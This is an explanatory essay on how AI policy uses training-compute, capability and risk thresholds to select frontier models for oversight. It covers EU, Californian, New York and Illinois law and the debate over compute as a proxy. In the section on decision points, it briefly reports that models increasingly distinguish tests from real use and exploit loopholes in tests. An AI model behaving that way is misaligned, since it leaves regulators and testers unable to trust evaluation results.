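# Capability predictions and the sorting of dangerous from safe AI systems in policy

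## Why policy needs predictions about AI models

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. The same model may answer questions in a chatbot, write software and summarise medical papers. Developers train such a model by having a computer work through a large body of text and other data and adjust the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Governments are interested in them because some of their abilities could help people do serious harm, for instance by finding weaknesses in software or guiding a novice towards a biological weapon.

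A regulator that wants to prevent such harm has to choose which models to examine, because thorough testing takes time and scarce experts. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, calls for outside testers to have long experience with the most advanced models, wide access to the model under test, and enough money and time. It warns that a shallow audit can give false assurance. No regulator could test every model on the market this thoroughly, so it has to choose models before it has test results to guide the choice.

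Mistakes can be hard to undo. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, nobody can contain an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) after its release, and others can retrain it to get around its safeguards. A developer may also lose control of weights it never meant to publish. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers who applied, but Anderljung and colleagues report that users had posted them on several websites within a week. Thieves could also take a model before its release. Running a model costs far less than training one, so many more people can misuse a frontier model than could have built it.

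### When regulators can decide

A regulator or the developer can step in at five points in a model's life. In the table, training compute means the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Moment | What the decision-maker can know | What remains a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned training compute, data and design; results from smaller and earlier models | Everything the finished model will be able to do |
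| During training | Test results from partly trained copies | What the rest of the training will add |
| Before internal use | Early test results from the finished model | What fuller tests will find; how the model will behave when staff put it to work |
| Before release | Results of fuller tests, by the developer and by outsiders | What a large public will get out of the model |
| After release | Actual use, incidents, users' discoveries | What later tools and further training will make possible |

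Before training, there is no model to test, but developers can experiment on smaller versions and extrapolate using scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's performance to its size, data or training compute. Training can take several months, and developers commonly save copies of the unfinished model to check its progress. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that regulators might require tests on those copies, because a dangerous ability that appears halfway through training could otherwise grow, or leak with the model, before anyone looks for it.

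Internal use of AI models is easy to overlook. Staff and hired testers often work with a model well before the public sees it, and it can have significant effects during that time. DeepMind announced its language model Gopher in December 2021, but the model's documentation suggests that the company had developed it by December 2020. A rule that applied only from release would have left Gopher uncovered for about a year.

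By the time of release the decision-maker should have proper test results, but these still leave room for doubt. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, finds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could escape notice. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because, even after testing the finished models, they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

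Evidence about a model's capabilities improves after release, sometimes years later. Users discovered that language models solve more problems when asked to reason step by step. Long after the first release of OpenAI's GPT-3, one user found a string of letters that made it malfunction in a way nobody had documented. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can respond to such discoveries by restricting or withdrawing it. Anderljung and colleagues propose a light reassessment about every three months. If the model's weights are open, little can be done by the time these discoveries are made.

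Lawmakers also need predictions because they write rules for models that do not exist yet. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) is a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an eventual worldwide halt to frontier AI development. According to the agenda, capability forecasts help policymakers judge when a measure will become necessary and which measures will work. They may also help people who disagree about policy find out whether their disagreement is really about when dangerous capabilities will arrive.

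### From compute to capability to risk

Policy debates often treat three questions as one: what the next model will be able to do, what the current model can do, and whether the current model is dangerous in use.

Policymakers have to rely on forecasts for the next model, but testers can measure the capability of a current one, meaning what it can do when competently prompted and given suitable tools. The result depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training. Testers who make little effort will underestimate a strong model. Danger in use depends not only on capability but also on who has access, which safeguards are in place, the model's propensity (what it tends to do of its own accord), and what people could do without the model. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, a model that can recite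 them adds little danger. Anderljung and colleagues accordingly count a capability as dangerous only where access to it significantly raises the risk of harm. Forecasters can therefore predict a model's capabilities correctly and still misjudge the harm it will cause.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how training compute, capability and risk are related. More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm, so compute serves as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. Both links are loose, and an estimate of risk based on compute is subject to the errors of both. Better data or a better algorithm can yield more capability from the same compute, and Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial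 training. Risk also depends on more than capability. A model that helps chemists find new medicines might also help terrorists develop toxins, but whether it does depends on how many people want to try, how able they are, and how well society has prepared.

Policies still use compute as a measure because it is easy to estimate, and developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. Measuring capability requires a model and a set of tests. Measuring risk also requires estimates of human behaviour that nobody can yet make reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose a different kind of threshold for each quantity, each with its own purpose.

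A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds as an initial filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny and perhaps for some early precautions, such as better protection of the weights. They would not use the thresholds to decide whether a developer may go ahead.

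A capability threshold is a specified level of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards or scrutiny. One example is the ability to guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon. The paper treats these thresholds as the main trigger for action, including an immediate pause where necessary, on the grounds that ability tests are more practical than risk estimates and a better indicator of danger than the number of operations used in training.

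A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, stated as likelihood and severity, that a regulator or company considers unacceptable. Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI version might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. In principle, risk thresholds should determine which models are acceptable, because they directly concern the harm the public cares about. But Koessler and colleagues judged in 2024 that risk estimates for AI were too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision, and that a strict limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates.

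Their compromise is to use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A regulator or company first states how much risk is too much. It then traces the routes by which a model could lead to harm and looks for the level of ability at which the risk would pass that limit without added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and day-to-day decisions rest mainly on it. A merit of this procedure is that it forces companies to ask how likely an ability is to lead to disaster. In the authors' view, companies had mostly asked whether disaster was possible and seldom how likely it was, which can make a capability threshold stricter than the risk warrants.

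### The unexpected-capabilities argument

Anderljung and colleagues argue that dangerous abilities do not arrive on a known schedule, which would mean that a regulator cannot simply wait for a set date. Models' overall performance, measured by their error on the task they train on, has improved smoothly as developers added compute, data and size. But researchers have seen language models improve quite suddenly at particular abilities, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Researchers dispute how much of this suddenness is real and how much comes from the way they score the tests.

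The argument would still hold if abilities improved smoothly, without sudden jumps. A general-purpose model can attempt more tasks than anyone could test, so it may have abilities nobody knows about. It can also gain abilities after release, when users fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) or connect it to search engines, calculators and other programs. The paper compares the model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with the tools available.

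The paper therefore concludes that rules should cover models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, since many of the precautions it proposes have to start before anyone knows whether a model has them. It concedes that in 2023 there was no rigorous way to tell in advance whether a planned model would turn out dangerous, so such a rule has to rely on predictions, some of which will be wrong.

Wrong predictions in AI policy are either false alarms, where a rule flags a harmless model for scrutiny, or misses, where it lets a dangerous model through. An airport metal detector makes both errors because it detects metal rather than weapons, so it goes off for a belt buckle but not for a ceramic knife. Turning up the sensitivity will catch more small steel blades, but it will also stop many more people with buckles, and the ceramic knife will still get through. A rule for AI models can also miss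 dangerous systems because of what it measures or covers. Researchers once set a specialised drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. A rule for general-purpose models would never have stopped that system, and Anderljung and colleagues would leave such systems to more targeted law.

A rule that waits for proof of danger will almost certainly miss some dangerous models, because the proof may come only after people have copied them. Covering every model would instead produce many false alarms. Anderljung and colleagues expect any workable definition to catch too many models, and they want clear exemptions for those with no reasonable chance of being dangerous. One option they raise is to exempt every model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, which cost about $100 million at the time. This would spare universities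 and small firms. Another is to exempt every model weaker than the most capable one that testers have shown to be safe. That would narrow the rule as knowledge accumulates, but regulators would still need to predict capabilities, because a planned model with less compute may turn out stronger if it has a better algorithm or better data.

The harm from false alarms is easy to underrate. The paper acknowledges that heavy requirements could slow useful work, including safety research, and could strengthen the companies already in the lead. Some of its authors worked for such companies, which is a reason to take the concession seriously.

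### The evidence dilemma

The same problem arises when choosing whole policies rather than judging single models. In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a study of California's frontier AI law by a team led by Scott Singer. The study describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so quickly that an early response may entrench policies that do not work, while a late one may leave society exposed to serious risks. Bengio and colleagues had described the dilemma in nearly the same terms in February, but put more weight on the evidence itself, which is slow to emerge and difficult to assess.

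California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is designed to produce evidence. It lets frontier developers design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the grounds for it, and it gives public bodies powers to check the companies' claims. This makes acting early less risky, because a duty to disclose does less damage than a ban if the fear behind it proves unfounded. The state still needs predictions to decide which companies the duty covers.

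The dilemma has also changed since the unexpected-capabilities argument first appeared. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues could point to no broadly capable model that seemed to have capabilities as dangerous as those they feared. By November 2026, Ziosi and the Carnegie team had reported that models had found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Regulators therefore no longer have to act on conjecture alone in computer security. The harder task is to predict which of the next models will be able to do this and how severe the harm could be.

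## Training compute as a first filter

The European Union and three American states use training compute to decide which AI models and developers fall under special rules. Developers can calculate training compute before training starts, and outsiders can often estimate it afterwards. But the capability of models trained with a given amount of compute changes from year to year, so a threshold set for this year's models may be a poor fit for next year's.

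### Estimating training compute

A language model takes in its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer carries out about two operations per parameter (a parameter is one of the model's weights) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how that parameter should change. Six operations per parameter per token gives the usual rule of thumb:

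$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $C$ is the training compute in FLOP, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, as many recent ones do, $N$ includes only those.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released with open weights in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

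$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade press article, reports that the Austrian regulator RTR arrived at the same figure. This figure is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a little over a third of the 10^26 in California's law. Meta would have stayed just under the EU threshold if it had stopped training the model at 4 trillion tokens, and would have needed about 41 trillion to pass California's.

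Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware used. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, training Llama would have taken 20,000 such chips ten weeks. A real run would take longer because chips don't sustain their rated speed throughout. For many commercial models, outsiders don't know the token count or the hardware with certainty, so the published compute figures are estimates.

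There is no standard method for measuring training compute. Heim and Koessler see little problem in this, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year, which makes small differences in accounting hardly matter. Their argument works well for identifying a model's generation, but it is weaker for a developer whose model is at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and whose legal duties depend on which computation it has to count.

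Which stages of training to count is also disputed. The formula covers only pretraining, the long first run in which the model learns from a large body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model and put it through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that scored well. Heim and Koessler would exclude these later stages. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and the highest figure they knew of was about 14%, excluding one small robotics model. Developers and their customers also fine-tune the same model many times, and measuring compute again each time would be a burden. In addition, the scaling laws behind this approach relate performance only to pretraining compute.

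Lawmakers chose to count more than pretraining compute. A recital to the EU's AI Act (an explanatory passage before the articles) counts all compute meant to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. California counts compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Later developments have favored the lawmakers' choice. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, observes that training after the pretraining stage has taken up more and more resources since late 2024, when reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, appeared.

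### Compute thresholds in law

| Law | Compute line (FLOP) | Company test | Main consequences above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, report serious incidents |
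| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 | Same as California | Similar duties, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same as California | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit |
| US Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 | None | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the government |

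The EU's AI Act places the strictest duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model falls into that class mainly by having "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model's specifications don't show whether it has such capabilities, so the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official online text of the provision, presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them unless someone shows otherwise.

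The developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once a model meets the condition or is going to. It may then argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its parameters, training data and number of users.

The Commission's guidelines also set a lower, indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for counting a model as general-purpose, provided it can do many kinds of task. Digital Magazin explains that a specialised system for weather forecasting or transcription would not qualify, however much compute was used to train it. Developers of models between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP mainly have to supply documentation and respect copyright.

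In July 2026 the EU made its first substantive changes to the Act through a regulation known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed the duties for many high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit assessment. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules for general-purpose models stayed on their original timetable. Article 51, as consolidated to 27 July 2026, also kept the 10^25 threshold.

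California's Senate Bill 53 classifies models by training compute and their developers by revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the act, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a company that makes such models and, with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. All frontier developers must publish a basic report on each new model and notify the state of serious incidents, and large ones must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law covers a developer once it has begun training a model with the intention of using more than 10^26 operations, so it can apply before the model exists.

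The legislature knew the definition would miss some models. It wrote in its findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the original RAISE Act defined large developers as those that spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. It also covered smaller models derived from larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 removed both features. The resulting text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same thresholds as California's law, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The spending test at least measured effort on AI, while the revenue test measures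 how well a company can bear the cost of compliance. A well-funded start-up with few sales can train a very capable model without reaching the revenue threshold.

Illinois then passed its own law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a threshold of 10^26 that likewise counts later modifications to an earlier model, and identifies the yearly independent audit as the main difference from the other two states' laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) shows that these were the three states with such laws as of October 2026. In practice, the laws also affect developers based elsewhere, because any major developer has users in these states.

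All three took their number from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to inform the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower figure for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A later executive order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models but gave no figure, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that this order leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency. A bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives would bring 10^26 back into federal law.

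It is debatable whether the 10^26 threshold ever had a good foundation. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, finds no strong technical basis for it and points out that no model on the market had reached it when the order appeared. Heim and Koessler regard that as deliberate, since the order was meant for future models. Both views can be right, because a government may have good reason to set a threshold just above the compute used for any existing model and still have no evidence that danger begins there rather than at 3 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^26.

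### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler also link compute loosely to capability, and capability to risk, and they explain the first link in more detail. Models trained with more compute have a lower loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token, and models with a lower loss tend to do better at useful tasks, though performance on a few tasks has got worse with scale before recovering. Greater capability raises risk both through misuse and because more people come to depend on the model. Heim and Koessler call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk".

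Supporters of using training compute as a first filter make a mostly practical case. Companies know in advance how much compute they will use, so regulators can ask for precautions during training. A test of the finished model would come too late for that. Compute is also a single number, whereas a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) goes out of date as models master it. Finally, outsiders can check the figure, since a company that rents out computing power can confirm how much a customer used without learning anything about the model's design or training data.

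Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 rental prices, the final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. A high threshold therefore exempts universities and small firms.

The main advantage of filtering by compute is that it is harder to evade than the alternatives. A developer can lower its compute figure only by training with less compute, which produces a weaker model if its methods stay the same. But it may be able to lower a benchmark score without giving up much real ability.

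Heim and Koessler insist, as do Koessler and colleagues, that compute should be an initial filter and should generally not determine which safeguards a model needs. The reason is that the cruder a measure is, the cheaper and more reversible the duties that depend on it should be. Notification, testing and risk assessment are cheap and reversible enough to depend on compute. A compute threshold can also justify some precautions from the start, as long as the developer may drop them if tests show that they were unnecessary. More expensive and more permanent measures should wait for the test results.

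Existing laws come fairly close to using training compute as a first filter. Executive Order 14110 mainly required developers to provide information. The EU Act also requires developers above the compute threshold to reduce systemic risks. Heim and Koessler thought this acceptable as long as the code of practice tied particular measures to test results, and they valued the developer's right of rebuttal for the same reason. California lets large developers choose their safeguards, but they must publish frameworks describing how they decide that a capability is dangerous and what they do about it.

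The condition does not determine where to set the compute threshold, and the paper distinguishes three options. A threshold above the frontier covers only the next generation of models, whose abilities are hardest to foresee, and may miss dangerous models that already exist. A threshold at the frontier also covers the current leading models. A threshold below the frontier gives a wide margin of safety but produces many false alarms. In 2024 the American threshold was an example of the first option and the European threshold an example of the second.

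Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model to pass the American threshold of 10^26, according to Maldonado. By October of that year, outside analysts estimated that only a few models had passed it, as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) reported in its analysis of California's law. The American threshold had therefore gone from above the frontier to at the frontier, and the European threshold was now below it, although nobody had amended either.

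### Hooker's and Cohere's objections

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, criticized these thresholds in a widely discussed 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that more compute does not necessarily bring more capability, and that more capability does not necessarily bring more risk, though the usual case for thresholds assumes both. Her employer, Cohere, which develops language models and so had a stake in where the thresholds were set, based its guide for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), on the essay.

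To support the first claim, Cohere cites small models that outperform larger ones. Falcon 180B (180 billion parameters) does worse than Llama 3 8B (8 billion), and BLOOM (176 billion) does worse than Cohere's own Aya 23 8B. These examples are accurate, but they compare size, while the laws use compute. Falcon 180B was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion, so by the formula above they took about 3.8 × 10^24 and 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Falcon had over twenty times as many parameters but only about five times the compute. That gap is much smaller than the parameter counts suggest, but it still supports Cohere's point, and the two models were released only about seven months apart.

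Cohere also lists things that raise capability without a matching rise in training compute, including cleaner data, better training methods, new model designs and the use of external tools. Heim and Koessler concede most of the list but argue that such improvements arrive gradually and spread to everyone, so the models with the most compute at any one time will still tend to be the most capable. Someone choosing which dozen models to examine this year mainly needs that ranking. It helps much less when the concern is a particular dangerous ability, which may have come within reach of models far down the ranking.

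The two papers disagree little about the second link, since both accept that risk depends on much besides capability. Heim and Koessler add that most requirements in AI law should have nothing to do with compute. For example, a small model can be as biased in hiring as a large one, and rules about hiring software should address that bias.

The two papers differ more in the standard they apply to a threshold, as their analogies show. Cohere compares compute thresholds with limits in medicine and aviation, such as the birth weight below which doctors consider a baby at risk, where long experience has linked the number to the harm. By that standard, 10^26 FLOP is inadequate. Heim and Koessler compare them with thresholds that only trigger an inquiry. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act requires an online platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks it creates for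 society, though reaching that number doesn't in itself make a platform harmful. This comparison suits the notification duty in the EU's AI Act well, but it suits less well any duty that continues to apply after a reassuring test result.

Cohere also complained in July 2024 that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds, which would draw attention away from present dangers. That was already doubtful for the European threshold. Inflection-2, a model from the start-up Inflection AI, had officially passed it, and analysts believed that GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra had too. Grok 3 has since passed the American threshold, and critics now complain that the thresholds will soon cover too many models.

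Developers may still be able to game a compute threshold. Cohere fears that they will arrange their work around it, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports the same concern about companies that stay just below 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue. Heim and Koessler reply that less compute means a weaker model, but this holds only if a developer keeps its methods unchanged, and a developer with access to a stronger model has another way to save compute.

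California's wording also leaves a gap concerning companies that build on other people's models. The count includes the compute a developer adds to "a preceding foundation model", but it is unclear whether it also includes the compute that went into that model. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considers both readings. If the earlier compute counts, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer by adapting one of the Chinese Qwen models for customer service. If it does not, companies such as Cursor and Harvey could fine-tune open-weight models and deploy systems near the frontier with little oversight. Lawfare proposes counting the cumulative compute and narrowing the definition of a frontier developer.

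### How compute and capability drift apart

Algorithmic efficiency is the best-measured cause of drift. Researchers keep finding model designs and training procedures that reach the same performance with fewer operations. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, analyzed more than 200 language prediction results from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. That is a yearly gain of about 2.8-fold, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Epoch's 2025 work, which used a wide set of benchmarks, estimated somewhat faster gains. These rates describe general performance, and nobody has measured one for an ability such as planning a cyberattack.

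Compounding makes the differences large. Suppose that some ability today requires a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The compute needed after $t$ years is $10^{26}/g^t$, where $g$ is the yearly gain:

| Yearly gain | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
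| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |

If efficiency improves threefold a year, the computation needed for the same ability falls below the American threshold almost at once and comes close to the European one after two years. With a sixfold gain, it is far below both by then. Heim and Koessler also cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. With cheaper hardware and the threefold gain, the $70 million training run in their example would cost about $4 million two years later. Many more organisations can afford that, and a threshold of 10^26 operations would not cover any of them.

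Better data has a similar effect. When developers remove duplicates and low-quality text, the model learns more from each training token, but the formula counts all tokens equally. Specialised data can have an even larger effect within its field. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which such data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would have. Such gains apply to narrow tasks, which are often what regulators worry about.

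Distillation breaks the link between compute and capability more directly. A developer uses a large "teacher" model to produce answers and trains a smaller "student" model on them. The student gains much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute because it does not have to learn everything from raw text. The EU recital counts the production of synthetic data, so the compute used to generate the teacher's answers may count toward the student's total. The recital does not mention the far larger amount used to train the teacher. New York's original law addressed this problem by expressly covering distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, as JD Supra, a legal news service, noted. The state dropped that provision when it adopted California's definition. That change increased the chance of missing a dangerous model more clearly than any other change lawmakers have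 made to these thresholds.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining changes how much capability developers get from a given amount of training compute. Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that pretraining might one day matter less for a model's final abilities. They expected any such shift to be slow, but it began within months. Reasoning models showed that developers could make large gains in mathematics and programming by applying reinforcement learning to a model they had already pretrained. Epoch estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about half a year earlier, because it focused on further training a smaller base model. OpenAI has published neither figure. If the estimate is right, ranking the two models by training compute would have put GPT-4.5, the weaker one, first. Epoch expected compute to grow again once companies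 had scaled up the new methods, so the case is better evidence that compute can misrank models in the short term than that it has permanently stopped tracking capability.

Training compute also leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models use when they answer a question. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses roughly a hundred times as much compute on the question as one that writes 1,000, while its training total stays the same. Within limits, users can make up for a smaller training run this way. Goemans and colleagues describe a technique that generates many attempts and repeatedly combines them, which allowed a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to match o3-mini, a much stronger reasoning model from OpenAI. They also report that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally superior Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5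 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Scores on selected tests exaggerate how close two models are overall, but a criminal with money can still buy extra compute for one task much more easily than he can train a model.

Tools and scaffolds come last, often after a model's release. A scaffold is software around a model that breaks a job into steps, passes results from one step to the next and lets the model use other programs. Google's Big Sleep system connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and in 2024 it found a previously unknown software vulnerability. In the autumn of 2025, a group backed by the Chinese state built an elaborate scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Scaffolds cost little compared with pretraining, and anyone can copy a good one once it is published. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements after pretraining can be worth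 as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They suggest that regulators set a threshold about ten times lower than they otherwise would, to allow for future improvements.

Training compute still matters. Several of these techniques work best on models that are already strong. Sophisticated scaffolds with many tools, for example, help more as the underlying model improves. Goemans and colleagues accept that models themselves still need to be governed, but argue for additional measures, such as regulating the systems that companies build on top of models and the cloud services that run them. The largest developers also use every efficiency gain that smaller ones use, and apply it to far more compute. Changes in what a given amount of compute can achieve therefore undermine a fixed threshold more than they undermine a ranking of models by compute. The models trained with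 the most compute probably still include most of the strongest ones, but a model just below a threshold set in 2023 can now do things that no model could do then.

### Moving the line

The number of models above each compute threshold is growing. Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast that by the end of 2028 between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26, each with 90% confidence. They expect the annual increase to grow each year. According to Maldonado, Epoch projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Such forecasts assume that investment in computing keeps rising, and shifts like the one at OpenAI could make them wrong by a year or two. Even at the low end of the forecasts, a rule meant for a handful of models would apply to dozens.

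In the EU, the Commission must amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". Article 51 mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Heim and Koessler read the AI Act as requiring the threshold to keep pace with the most advanced models, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with them. On that reading, the current threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations is overdue for an increase.

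Each year, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer and recommend changes, but only the legislature can adopt them. The first review is due by 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports. Under the act, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Heim and Koessler credit compute with nearly the same advantages, so the review is unlikely to abandon it, even if it recommends a different threshold. New York's procedure is looser. From 2028, the office in charge of the law will report every year and may recommend updates.

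Whether a threshold should rise or fall is less clear. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, because dangerous abilities will need less compute. But the same gains, together with cheaper hardware, will let smaller developers reach any given threshold, and experience may show that many of the models above it are harmless, which are both reasons to raise it. Heim and Koessler add that the answer depends on how many people want to misuse such models and how well society can defend itself. A regulator that lowered the threshold to track one dangerous ability, as in the table above, would reach 10^25 FLOP in about two years at the threefold rate, and would then have to supervise more than a hundred models if Kumar and Manning are right. A regulator that raised the threshold to keep up with the frontier would have few models to supervise, but would miss models below the threshold that had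 the dangerous ability.

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far. They expect that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which would keep a regulator's workload manageable. But older models would drop out of the rule as the frontier advanced, even if they had become no safer, and a developer could not be sure whether its model was covered without knowing the size of its competitors' largest training runs.

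Heim and Koessler would rather supplement compute than replace it. They suggest adding measures such as the number of users, to catch the most widely used models, or tests of what a model can do, to catch the most capable. Maldonado wants Congress to go further and have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on the relevant capabilities, with a process for updating it regularly. This would address the drift directly, but it would lose the main convenience of compute, which is that developers know how much a model will use before they train it.

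## Predicting what a larger model will be able to do

Most forecasts of what a planned model will be able to do work in two steps. Forecasters first estimate the loss that a given amount of training compute will produce, then the score that a model with that loss will get on a particular task, such as solving maths problems or finding a flaw in software. Forecasts of loss are often right to within 1%, but forecasts of task scores range from very good to worthless. Regulators need task scores because they can infer little from loss alone about what people could do with the model.

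### From compute to loss

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, give the usual formula:

$$L \approx E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Researchers find the other five numbers by training a set of small models and fitting the formula to their losses. The term with $N$ is the error from the model being too small, and the term with $D$ is the error from too little data. Both shrink as the developer adds compute. $E$ is the irreducible term, which remains however large the model gets because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can know for certain which word follows "She opened the door and saw a".

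If the developer divides its compute between size and data in the best way, the formula reduces to a single power law in compute:

$$L \approx E + \frac{K}{C^{\gamma}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Suppose that $E$ is 1.7 and $\gamma$ is 0.15, and that the current model has a loss of 2.10, of which 0.40 is reducible. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part by $10^{-0.15}$, or about 0.71, lowering the loss to 1.98. A hundred times the compute lowers it to 1.90. Each tenfold increase takes ten times as much additional compute as the last and lowers the loss by less, but the forecaster knows roughly by how much.

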